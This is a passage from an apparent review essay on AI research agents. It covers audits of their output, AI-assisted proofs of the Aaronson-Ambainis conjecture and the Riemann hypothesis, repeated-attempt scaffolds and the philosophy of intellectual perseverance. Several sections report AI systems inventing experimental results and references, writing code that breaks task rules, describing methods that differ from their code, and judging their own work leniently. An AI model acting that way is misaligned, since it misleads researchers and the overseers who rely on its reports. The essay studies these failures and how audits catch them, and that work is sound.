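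Even with the full record, the model would raise enough false alarms to be a problem in practice. If one paper in ten had a fault, then in every 100 papers the model would flag about 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so roughly three quarters of the flagged papers would be sound. A journal could therefore use the model to choose which papers to examine more closely, but not to decide which to reject.

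Newer models seem to be better auditors. In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded their work. It treated each agent's final report as unproven, traced every number to the run that produced it, and recalculated results from the saved outputs where necessary. Human graders scored all 396 runs without seeing its grades. Its verdicts agreed with theirs with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. The model in Luo and colleagues' test scored 0.48 with the paper alone and 0.75 with the full record. The comparison is loose because the *RECLAIM* figure measures agreement on whether an agent had reproduced a claim, not on whether it had cheated.

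### Training and other possible causes

The way developers train base models may partly explain this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the finished report, a convincing fabrication scores as well as a real result and probably better than an honest account of failure. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training on human ratings made their models too likely to produce output that pleases people. Chen, Xiong and colleagues suggest that Claude Code had learned to prioritise output that looks complete over output that is correct, though neither team tested its explanation.

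Researchers could directly test whether reinforcement learning affects how often a model invents results. They would give the same experiments, including some that are impossible to run, to versions of the model from before and after that training, and count how often each version invented results. Without such a test, the link between training and faked results is only a reasonable guess.

Some fabrication has a simpler cause in how the system is built. Meng and colleagues had five systems write 15 papers each, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the base model. In one system, AutoResearchClaw, the component that writes the paper has no information about how the final program works, so it makes up a description. Only 3 of its 15 papers described the method that the code used. The share of invented references was zero in the two systems that built their reference lists from database searches and highest,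 at 21%, in one that relied on the model's memory. Since all five systems used the same base model, the scaffold must explain most of these differences.

### Audits of newer systems

The strongest evidence that newer systems fake less comes from Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*. Their system, developed mainly at Google Cloud AI Research, runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. They applied the audit Meng and colleagues designed, which re-runs the code to check the reported score, looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, searches academic databases for every reference, and compares the method in the paper with the code.

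| System | Scores reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, 2025 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
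| ScientistTwo without correction | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 19 of 1,840 | 39 of 50 |
| ScientistTwo | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 1,814 | 49 of 49 |

ScientistTwo's rows are not directly comparable with the others because it worked on problems from recent machine-learning papers, while the first five systems all worked on the same five problems in computer systems. Meng and colleagues attribute most of The AI Scientist's ten rule violations to a mismatch between its instructions and these tasks, and they advise against comparing it with the other systems on the second and fourth checks.

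ScientistTwo's developers ran its audit themselves, and several of them had helped design the audit method for ScientistOne, their earlier system. In the ScientistOne audit, people confirmed every fault flagged by the first three checks and a sample of the verdicts from the fourth. Confirming flagged cases removes false alarms but does not find faults the checks missed.

ScientistTwo also corrects its papers before the audit, using agents that check for nearly the same faults as the audit does. One discards solutions that break the rules, another replaces invented references, and a third compares the paper with the code. The perfect results in the last row therefore show that the system can pass the checks it prepares for. An outside audit with different checks would be more convincing.

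The row without correction better shows how the system behaves when nothing catches its mistakes. Every score was real, and about 1% of the references were invented, but in 11 of 50 papers the described method did not match the code. ScientistTwo fixes this by rewriting the description to match the code. Readers then learn which method the system used, but if the system had replaced a difficult method with an easier one, the easier one would remain.

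None of the four checks is designed to detect selective reporting, since the luckiest of many runs can reproduce perfectly. ScientistTwo chooses its best idea by comparing results on the full benchmark, and it stops without writing a paper if no idea beats the existing method. It produced no paper for 21 of its 107 problems. Stopping is better than faking a success, but it means the system does not publish negative results.

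In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), models from three companies audited the same 40 runs, in which recent agents tried to improve a score on scientific tasks. None found cheating, although a pilot study had. The auditors caught every case in a set of runs known to contain cheating, so the result was not simply due to lenient auditing. With only 40 runs, however, the true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 7%. Kirgis and colleagues likewise found no significant reward hacking in their two shadow evaluations.

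Outright invention of experimental results has probably become rarer, as well as easier to catch. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. In 2026, all 50 scores from ScientistTwo could be reproduced, even without its correcting agents. This evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have run an old and a new model through the same test, such as the ten *MLR-Bench* tasks. Much of the decline in invented references is due to better scaffolds, which look references up or check them afterwards.

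There is less reason to think the other kinds of faking have declined. A mismatch between method and code in 11 of 50 papers is a high rate for a 2026 system. Nobody has repeated Luo and colleagues' selection test on newer systems, and the agents in Lee and colleagues' recent test usually judged their own work too leniently.

Auditing has also improved, but it depends on access to the logs and code, and on someone using them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports no major scientific error in the part of the agents' output that its two authors had checked, but they had not checked most of it and estimate that a full review would take them months.

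## Hard problems that automated systems have solved

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several theorems that specialists had failed to prove for years or decades. These proofs are the strongest evidence against the view that such systems give up on hard problems. They are hard to fake, because a computer can check every step. But the accounts differ in how much of the work people did and how many attempts they disclose.

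### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The best-known quantum speedups rely on a pattern in the input, such as the repetition that Peter Shor's method uses to factor large numbers. A random string of 0s and 1s almost never has such a pattern. Could a quantum computer still answer a yes-or-no question about a random string with exponentially fewer looks at it than an ordinary computer needs?

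Earlier research had turned this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum computer looks at the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer that could estimate this polynomial from a few bits could therefore imitate the quantum one. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

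f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping bit 4 always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 3 has an influence of 0.01. Flipping bit 1 changes f by 0.2 if bit 2 is 1 and has no effect otherwise, so bits 1 and 2 each have an influence of 0.02. The total influence is 0.30. If a computer reads only bit 4 and finds a 1, f must be between 0.6 and 0.9, and the unread bits have a total influence of only 0.05.

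The conjecture is that some bit always has a sizeable influence. More exactly, if a polynomial of degree d has values that stay between 0 and 1 and vary by more than a fixed amount, at least one of its bits has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d, however long the string is. An ordinary computer can read that bit, simplify the polynomial and repeat until the value hardly varies. The influences add up to at most d, and each reading lowers the average total by the influence of the bit read, so the computer needs, on average, no more readings than a fixed power of d. If the conjecture were false, the influence might be spread so thinly over a million bits that reading a few of them would be useless.

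Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls that some researchers and graduate students organised their whole research programmes around the conjecture. An attempted proof in 2019 turned out to be wrong. In August 2026, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan proved the prediction about quantum computers for the special case where the computer queries its input in a fixed number of parallel rounds.

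Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, then ran its own research system on the full conjecture, using instances of a non-public Anthropic model. On the third day, the system had a complete proof that Lean accepted. Lean is a proof assistant: every definition and proof step is written as code, and a small core called the kernel checks that each step follows. PSI next ran the system on related open problems, and in the process it improved the original result twice. The proof establishes an influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶.

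The system drew on earlier ideas, which PSI credits to Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. People had also chosen the problem and stated it precisely. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the project. InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Halverson checked the proof and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version. Blanc and colleagues also read the proof, told PSI that it combined several lines of work "in a rather magical way", and wrote a shorter exposition. By 8 November, according to Aaronson, human experts had gone through the proof and understood it, although he had not yet done so himself.

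The result is narrower than some headlines implied. Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the theorem limits how often a computer must read its input and does not cover total computing time. Aaronson adds that it does not affect Shor's algorithm, and he thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

PSI reports that the successful run took three days, but neither its announcement nor Aaronson's post seems to give the number of instances or of any earlier failed runs. Aaronson also doesn't know how much the scaffold contributed compared with the model. The missing numbers matter for judging persistence, because one agent could have kept returning to the same difficulty, or hundreds of agents could each have tried something and mostly given up. In either case, the system as a whole did not stop at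 a weaker result, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a tight limit on the error in the standard estimate of how many prime numbers lie below any given number. For example, about 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate would be off by no more than about 1.1 million.

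On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, because the written version took up more than 250,000 pages. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

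The human contribution to the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is clearer and larger. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Alpöge says he pointed out the direction and Claude proposed the crucial chain of "theta lifts", a construction that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

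At least one earlier attempt had failed. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had been unable to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Human researchers often persevere with hard problems in this way, with a failed attempt producing something useful and someone trying again. But the decision to keep going over those months was largely a mathematician's, so the proof is weaker evidence than PSI's about what a system does when left alone.

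Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements. First, the formal statement had to express the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had already confirmed that it did, because the statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Second, the code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Third, the theorem at the end of the code had to match the one in the library, which two separate tools confirmed. Fourth, the proof had to be valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, so a bug in one of them could not have let an error through. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also ran his own checks on university computers and found no errors.

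These checks establish that the proof is correct but don't explain why it works. Rubinstein's working guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, ran to 265 pages in its second version and relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Experts understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof within weeks, but understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could take years.

### Other proofs and the missing failures

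There are many more results like these two. In October 2026, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, and Torres reports that most came from a single prompt. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes trying GPT-5.5 on one of the problems a month before OpenAI sent him its proof. The model made little progress. The problem concerns players who share quantum entanglement and play many copies of a game at once. Yuen had shown in 2016 that their chance of winning every copy falls at least polynomially with the number of copies, and the open question was whether it falls exponentially. His trial was informal, but it suggests that on such problems the choice of model and the effort behind it can matter more than a user's willingness to ask again.

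Another case concerns ω, the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying two large square tables of numbers grows with their size. If ω were 3, doubling the tables' width would take eight times the work, as it does with the schoolbook method. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recounts that OpenAI proved on 6 October that ω is at most 9/4, and seven weeks later that it is exactly 9/4. The second proof surprised him more. An upper bound needs only one good algorithm, but a lower bound has to rule out every faster algorithm anyone could write, so a program cannot prove one by gradually speeding up its best algorithm.

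All of these are successes, and companies have little reason to announce the problems their systems failed to solve. OpenAI's 377 results would be more impressive if it had tried 500 problems than if it had tried 50,000. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from the October release and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If he is right, OpenAI failed to solve a problem that PSI's system solved.

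The Riemann hypothesis is less open to the suspicion that AI companies choose whichever famous problems turn out to be easy. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that people had for decades named the problem in advance as a test of very capable AI. This answers the objection about the choice of problem, but not the question of how many attempts the solution took.

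### How persistence comes from outside the model

A base model has no stake in a problem and no memory of it between calls. Any apparent persistence over days must therefore come partly from the scaffold or from a person. Developers can supply it in four main ways.

The simplest way to keep an agent working is a loop that restarts it. When the agent says it has finished, the scaffold tests the work and, if it fails, sends the agent back with the same goal. The project can continue even if the agent gives up fifty times. The repeat of the TabPFN run with GPT-5.6 Sol showed that this prevents early stopping but doesn't improve the agent's choice of what to do next.

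Running attempts in parallel saves time by using more computing power at once. If one attempt takes a day, 3,000 attempts in a row would take more than eight years, but 1,000 copies of the agent could make them in three days. The length of a run is therefore a poor measure of the effort behind it. The system could succeed even if each copy were no more persistent than the agents in the shadow evaluations, as long as some copies happened to start in a promising direction.

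Stored memory lets later attempts use the results of earlier ones. The scaffold records what each agent tried and the result, then includes a selection of these notes in the next agent's instructions. This reduces repeated work, but an error in the notes can spread to later agents. For example, if an idea failed only because of a bug and the notes list it as a dead end, every later agent may avoid it.

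With an automatic checker, a scaffold can determine when to stop. Lean is an unusually good checker because it rejects invalid steps and reports where the problem is, so the agent has something definite to fix. Users can also mark a step as blank, and Lean can report which results still depend on a blank. A scaffold can split a long proof into smaller statements, give each to a different agent, and keep every part that passes, so the work accumulates even if no single agent stays with it for long. The TabPFN agent had nothing comparable, since ten reviews in a row gave its paper the same score.

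Two AI scientist systems show how these parts fit together when the task is an experiment instead of a proof. DeepScientist, which Weng, Zhu and colleagues described in 2025, ran for about a month on three problems in machine learning:

- finding which step caused a failure in a group of cooperating agents
- speeding up the output of language models
- detecting AI-written text

The system treats research as a search in which each test takes substantial resources. A language model estimates how useful each idea is likely to be, and the scaffold balances promising ideas against unexplored ones. Ideas that do well in an experiment move on to a fuller analysis, and a shared memory stores the findings, including failures.

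The system generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 and kept 21 that made progress. The project used more than 20,000 hours of GPU time, or about 950 for each success. Its final methods beat the best existing ones by 183.7%, 1.9% and 7.9% on the three problems. People chose the problems and the existing methods to improve on, and three experts supervised the runs and filtered out hallucinations.

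DeepScientist persisted through more than a thousand failures, but it did not necessarily test each idea fairly. In a sample of 300 failed tests, roughly 60% had ended because of implementation errors, so some of the ideas behind them may have been good. Its handling of individual ideas was therefore close to the premature abandonment that Kirgis and colleagues observed, though it tried enough ideas to make up for this.

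EvoScientist (2026) relies more on memory. One agent proposes ideas, a second runs the experiments, and a third turns the record of both into advice for later projects. This advice is kept in two stores, one for research directions that looked feasible or failed, and one for ways of preparing data and training models that worked well in earlier code. The system is meant to avoid repeating failed experiments, a common fault in programs that start every project from the same fixed instructions. The record of failed directions is useful only if the third agent can distinguish ideas that were bad from ideas that failed because they were badly executed.

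### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct solution. The chance that 3,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A system with a perfect checker would therefore succeed about 95% of the time, even though almost every attempt fails.

With an imperfect checker, the picture changes. Suppose that it accepts every correct solution but also passes 1% of the wrong ones:

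| Attempts | Chance of at least one correct solution | Correct solutions expected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 | 30 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 100 |

After 3,000 attempts, the system has accepted about 33 solutions, of which three are right. More attempts do not raise the share that are right, because right and wrong solutions grow at the same rate. In every row, about one accepted solution in eleven is correct. A second checker would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If it also passed 1% of wrong solutions, it would let through 0.3 of the 30 on average, and about ten in every eleven accepted solutions would be right. Two language models that accept the same arguments would not be independent in this way.

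Current checkers for research papers accept far more than 1% of bad papers. Lu and colleagues' Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that a conference had rejected. At that rate, a system that made 3,000 attempts would accept more than 1,500 bad ones along with its two or three good ones. Agents that revise their work until it passes would do even worse, because they would learn what the checker overlooks. This is a large part of why repeated attempts work well for proofs but poorly for whole papers.

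The attempts also need to be independent, which is doubtful because models produce a narrow range of ideas. For example, a model might have a 1 in 500 chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the other half, because it never comes up with the idea they require. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but 3,000 attempts at each problem would now solve only about half of them, and 30,000 would do no better. A different model or a hint from a person might then help more than any number of further attempts. Alpöge's guidance may have played that role in the Riemann proof.

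DeepScientist's results give a rough idea of real success rates. It had one success for every 52 tests, and at that rate a system would need about 155 tests for a 95% chance of at least one success. But its 21 successes came from three problems and built on one another. Each only had to beat an existing method's score, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a system would solve an open problem.

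### ScientistTwo's 86 wins

ScientistTwo, the system that Nam and colleagues audited for fabrication, has the broadest result of this kind. They gave it 107 problems from recent machine-learning papers, and it beat the existing method on 86 of them (80%). The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym beat its baselines in one of 15 runs. The two tests used different problems, budgets and base models, so the gap does not measure progress directly, but it is large enough to make the older ResearchGym result a poor guide to what systems can do in late 2026.

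The scores held up in the audit, but small wins may be due to chance because ScientistTwo keeps the best of several ideas. If it tried five ideas, each exactly as good as the existing method, at least one would score higher by chance 97% of the time. If a win required a lead of two standard errors, that figure would drop to about 11%. A count of wins therefore means little without the margins, and the most convincing wins would be those that held up on data the system had not used to choose its idea.

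None of ScientistTwo's 86 wins tests open-ended research, if that means deciding whether a question is worth asking and what would count as an answer, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong. In all 107 cases, an earlier paper had already settled the question, the data, the measure of success and the method to beat.

That standard is strict, though, and the Aaronson-Ambainis proof would also fail it. A system working on a fixed question can do anything from adjusting a few settings to inventing a new kind of method, and either could raise its score. Experts could read the 86 papers without knowing the scores and sort the methods into adjustments, combinations of known techniques and new approaches. They would also have to read the code, since the audit showed that the method a paper describes may differ from the one in the code.

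On the other 21 problems, ScientistTwo found no improvement and, following its rule, wrote no paper, whereas the TabPFN agent had to submit a paper whatever it found. Whether an agent stops honestly or continues with a poor idea may therefore depend partly on what its developers let it submit.

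## Whether research needs perseverance as an intellectual virtue

An intellectual virtue is a quality that makes someone an excellent thinker, such as open-mindedness or intellectual courage. Some philosophers count perseverance among these virtues, and they mean something close to staying with a hard question for as long as it deserves and no longer, which the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to do. Their failures are an engineering problem if good research requires only the behaviour, but if it requires the virtue itself and a program cannot have it, better tools and larger budgets will not turn AI scientists into good researchers.

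### Between giving up too easily and obstinacy

The philosopher Nathan King (not the King who wrote *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*) defines intellectually virtuous perseverance in the Blog of the APA's *Should Philosophy Classrooms Get Gritty?* (2018). It is a disposition to continue an intellectual effort for an appropriate amount of time, working seriously, for the sake of goods such as truth or understanding, despite obstacles. It lies between what King calls irresolution, a tendency to give up too early, and intransigence, a tendency to give up too late or never. The philosopher Heather Battaly has a similar account. She calls the two vices capitulation and recalcitrance, according to Clemente (2022) in *Pedagogical Virtues*.

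These vices correspond to premature abandonment and obstinacy, but a vice is a lasting disposition, while premature abandonment is a single act. Even a persevering researcher sometimes drops a good idea too soon, so two failed projects cannot show that a model lacks the disposition to persevere.

The difficult part of the definition is the appropriate amount of time. King rules out trivial projects, such as counting blades of grass, and projects the researcher knows to be impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine. For projects between these extremes, *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) treats the decision as an investment. A researcher weighs what they might learn from an idea, and how likely they are to learn it, against the time and resources the work would take.

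Suppose an ambitious idea has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 100 units and takes resources worth 3 units to pursue, for an expected gain of 7. A safer idea has a 50% chance of producing a result worth 10 and takes resources worth 2, for an expected gain of 3. A researcher gives the ambitious idea a quick test that would detect a working idea only 30% of the time, and the idea fails. Its chance of success drops from 10% to about 7%, and its expected gain to about 4. That is still more than the safer idea offers, so an agent that switched now would be giving up too early. Duerr and Fischer doubt that researchers can usually put numbers on such judgements, but the example shows why failing a weak test is a poor reason to quit.

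Duerr and Fischer also separate accepting an idea from pursuing it. Accepting an idea means treating it as true, which takes strong evidence. Pursuing it means judging that it deserves more work, which can be reasonable even when the evidence is thin. The agent that submitted an isopropyl ester as its answer after its own simulation had ruled the ester out was wrong to accept the idea, though it would not have been wrong to run one more check on it.

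Good researchers also look for experiments that will teach them something whatever the result. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected the Large Hadron Collider to be worth its cost even if it showed that the particle did not exist. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, failure in a small test gave little evidence about the idea.

For King, an obstacle requires perseverance only if it is hard for the particular inquirer. In Clemente's example, a short essay on Aristotle's theory of virtue may require perseverance from a new student but not from a specialist. By this standard, the TabPFN agent's ten rounds of revision may have required none, if a program does not get bored or discouraged. The agent's difficulty seems to have been in changing direction.

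### Whether the motive must be a love of truth

King thinks perseverance is an intellectual virtue only when it is motivated at least partly by a love of truth. Someone who seeks knowledge only for prestige or a good grade may work just as long and hard, but King does not call that a virtue. A researcher can also want a career, as long as she really wants to know the answer.

Battaly is less strict. She distinguishes the trait of perseverance, a tendency to overcome obstacles in pursuit of one's intellectual goals, from the virtue of perseverance. As Clemente explains her wider theory, a stable disposition can be an intellectual virtue either because its motives are good or because it reliably succeeds. *Intellectual virtue* (Battaly, 2018) describes the two schools these options come from. For reliabilists, any stable disposition that reliably produces true beliefs is a virtue, even good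 eyesight. Responsibilists count only acquired character traits, over which a person has some control. A program could in principle have a reliabilist virtue without wanting anything.

Andrew Wiles is a clear case of perseverance on either account. He worked for seven years on Fermat's last theorem, a problem about whole numbers that had been open for more than 350 years, before announcing a proof in 1993. A reviewer then found a gap, which Wiles closed a year later, with help from Richard Taylor, by going back to a method he had given up. He showed perseverance less because he succeeded than because he accepted that the gap was real, dropped the argument that failed and reconsidered an earlier choice. Someone who had spent the same years defending the faulty proof until a colleague happened to repair it would have succeeded by luck and shown intransigence instead.

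One of King's examples is Tycho Brahe, who built observatories and spent decades measuring the positions of the planets, hoping to support a system of circular orbits. After his death, Johannes Kepler used the measurements to show that the orbits are not circles. King still considers Brahe persevering because he had good reason at the time to expect success. Battaly can agree even without considering Brahe's motives, since reliability depends on what a disposition tends to produce, not on a single outcome. Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, kept trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle long after mathematicians had explained his errors, and King considers him intransigent.

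A program that restarts an agent whenever it stops will continue despite every obstacle until someone turns the program off. It fails both accounts, regardless of motive, because it has no step for checking whether continuing is worthwhile. It would carry on even if another team had already published the answer. A better version could estimate the remaining chance of success after each attempt, change its approach when the estimate fell, and stop when the question no longer justified more work. If it did this well across many problems, it could have the virtue on Battaly's account. On King's account, it would also have to care about the answer.

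### Grit, evidence and commitment

Grit is the nearest everyday word for perseverance, but King points out on the Blog of the APA that people can have too much grit, whereas virtuous perseverance is by definition never excessive. An essay in *The virtues of endurance*, a collection he edited (King, 2025), classes grit as a skill and perseverance as a virtue. The distinction is useful here because it is easier to imagine a program having a skill than a virtue.

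Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, argue that people often quit because setbacks convince them that they will fail, not because they run out of willpower. Gritty people keep their confidence for longer, which Morton and Paul call epistemic resilience. They can do this without ignoring the evidence, because the evidence about a long project is usually inconclusive and reasonable people can differ over how much of it they need before giving up. Committing to a goal raises that threshold, within limits, so a committed person can reasonably continue when an outsider would give up.

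For example, suppose there is an even chance that a method can solve a problem, and that if it can, each attempt has a 10% chance of working. After 11 failures, the chance that the method can solve the problem is about 24%. After 28, it is about 5%. An observer might give up on the method after 11 failures and a committed researcher after 28, even though they agree about the odds. After 100 failures, the chance is below 1 in 30,000, and anyone still hopeful that the method will work would be deluded.

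In a scaffold, such a threshold could be a number. The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved as if theirs was too low for their ambitious ideas and too high for their weaker ones. Morton and Paul add that the right threshold depends on circumstances. People in poverty may do better to respond quickly to bad news, because they cannot afford a long failure. An agent with more than half its credit unspent did not face that constraint.

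Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, objects that commitment cannot be what makes persistence rational. He compares a graduate student who keeps trying to publish a paper with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine at similar odds. Both are committed, but only the student seems rational. Marušić's explanation is that her efforts affect the outcome. She can revise the paper creatively after each rejection, but the gambler has no creative way to play a slot machine.

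A program that only restarts an agent resembles the gambler, but Marušić allows that the gambler could be rational if playing cost very little. Repeated attempts at a proof may likewise be reasonable when Lean can check them, and some of what looks like perseverance in the proofs of autumn 2026 may have been this kind of gambling. An agent that learns from each failure and changes its approach is more like the student, whether or not it feels anything.

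Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, expected more of a researcher than a sensible threshold. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he argued that knowing is an art even in the exact sciences, and that the knower's personal commitment is a logically necessary part of it. Scientists hold themselves to standards they believe apply to everyone, and they have what Polanyi called a calling. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* explains that the word suggests both something given and an obligation, because people do not choose the body and society they start from but must still act responsibly within them. A model does not choose its training either, so lack of choice alone cannot rule out a calling, but it is much less clear that a model has any obligations.

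Skill and commitment can also exist separately. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) discusses a disagreement between Polanyi and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Polanyi held that recognising a good problem already takes an unspoken sense of what would solve it. Simon replied that a searcher needs only a way to generate candidates, a test for whether a candidate is a solution, and explicit rules of thumb to guide the search.

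Chuma and colleagues think AlphaProof, a system that searches for proofs and checks them in Lean, supports half of Simon's reply. In their view, a generator and a test are enough, but a learned sense of what is promising guides the search, and nobody can put that sense into rules. Two of the paper's authors work for a company that sells the memory technology the paper promotes, though this point does not depend on that technology. If the point is right, a machine can have something like the unspoken skill that Polanyi described and still lack the commitment.

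### An argument in five steps

These accounts suggest an argument that AI scientists cannot do the most valuable research well:

1. Important questions resist first attempts.
2. Answering them takes effort that continues despite failure but responds to evidence.
3. Only a motivated disposition in the inquirer reliably supplies such effort.
4. AI scientists lack that disposition.
5. So AI scientists cannot do such research well.

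The conclusion follows only if "disposition" means the same thing throughout. If it means a tendency to behave in a certain way, step 4 is a claim about current systems that could be false of newer ones. If it includes wanting to know the truth, it is easier to deny that a program has the disposition but much harder to show that research needs it. Much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between these two meanings.

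The first two steps of the argument need less defence, though how hard a question is depends on who is trying to answer it. Specialists had failed for years to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and PSI's system proved it in three days. The effort also doesn't have to come from a single agent if a program can check whether an answer is right. But many important questions have no such test, and for those both steps are plausible.

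### Whether only a motive will do

A researcher's motive matters most when nobody is checking the work. An agent that works for a score has no reason to continue the research once it finds an easier way to get the score, and some systems in 2025 got theirs by making up results. A researcher who wants to know the answer gains nothing by inventing it. She is also likely to notice when the score no longer measures what she cares about, which no list of rules can fully anticipate.

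This shows that a love of truth helps, but not that other motives can't take its place. Clemente mentions someone who works hard to find a cure for cancer only to get rich. Most people would hesitate to call this person virtuous, but the cure would work just as well. Caring about the truth also doesn't guarantee that a person responds to evidence. Hobbes didn't, though he may have cared about the truth a great deal.

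Functionalists reply that an inquirer should be judged by what it does. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research. They call an AI system an epistemic agent if it pursues goals such as knowledge without sustained human input and shapes the information around it. For their purposes, the system need not truly have justified beliefs, because it can produce justified results as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

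However, a disposition can be reliable in some conditions and not in others. Clemente uses a standard philosophical example in which a man with good eyesight passes through a county full of fake barn fronts. His usual way of recognising barns is reliable elsewhere but not there. New research often takes an inquirer into similarly unfamiliar conditions, so an agent that persisted sensibly on a thousand test problems might fail on a question unlike any of them. Human researchers face the same difficulty. To defend the claim that the virtue requires a motive, someone would have to show that a love of truth carries over to new conditions better than a well-trained habit does. None of these philosophers offers evidence for that.

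Behaviour might reveal something about motive. *On the value of changing your mind* argues that changing one's mind in the right way is what establishes a commitment to the truth, because it goes as far as possible towards ruling out an ulterior motive. Someone who was right from the start never gets the chance to show that commitment. By that standard, a high score on ordinary questions is little evidence of an AI scientist's commitment. Zhang and Li's test, which reversed the evidence and checked whether the agents' answers followed, is more informative, but it could not identify an agent that changes its mind only because graders reward it for doing so.

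According to Chuma and colleagues, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued in 2023 that people cannot offload intellectual virtues to technology. This is hard to deny if a virtue includes valuing the truth. A person who starts a program on Friday and collects a proof on Monday has not persevered over the weekend, and the program has not done so for them.

But that may not make the proof any worse. Pritchard's view is about who has the virtue, and the five-step argument is about what good research requires, so one bears on the other only if people must do some part of the research, such as choosing the question or deciding whether to trust the answer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with this, since it may have depended on Levent Alpöge's perseverance as well as on Claude's ideas.

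Handing work over to AI may also weaken people's own abilities. Chuma and colleagues cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who found that after a few months of routine AI assistance, experienced doctors detected fewer growths in colonoscopies performed without it. They also cite Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that programmers who learned a new software library with AI assistance understood it less well. Perseverance, as a virtue that people acquire through practice, could plausibly fade in the same way, though neither result is about perseverance.

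Philip Kitcher's work on scientific communities casts doubt on the idea that the individual inquirer must have the disposition. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he argued that a community can do better when its members do not all choose the method that looks best, and that a desire for credit can lead them to divide the work well even if nobody aims to.

Suppose 100 researchers can choose between two independent methods. One has a 70% chance of success with 70 people working on it, the other has a 30% chance with 30 people, and adding more people to either makes no difference. The community has a 70% chance of an answer if everyone chooses the better method, but a 79% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.7) if they split 70 to 30. Researchers who want credit have a reason to split this way, because each then has a 1% chance of making the discovery, compared with 0.7% if all 100 use the better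 method, leaving aside cases where both methods succeed.

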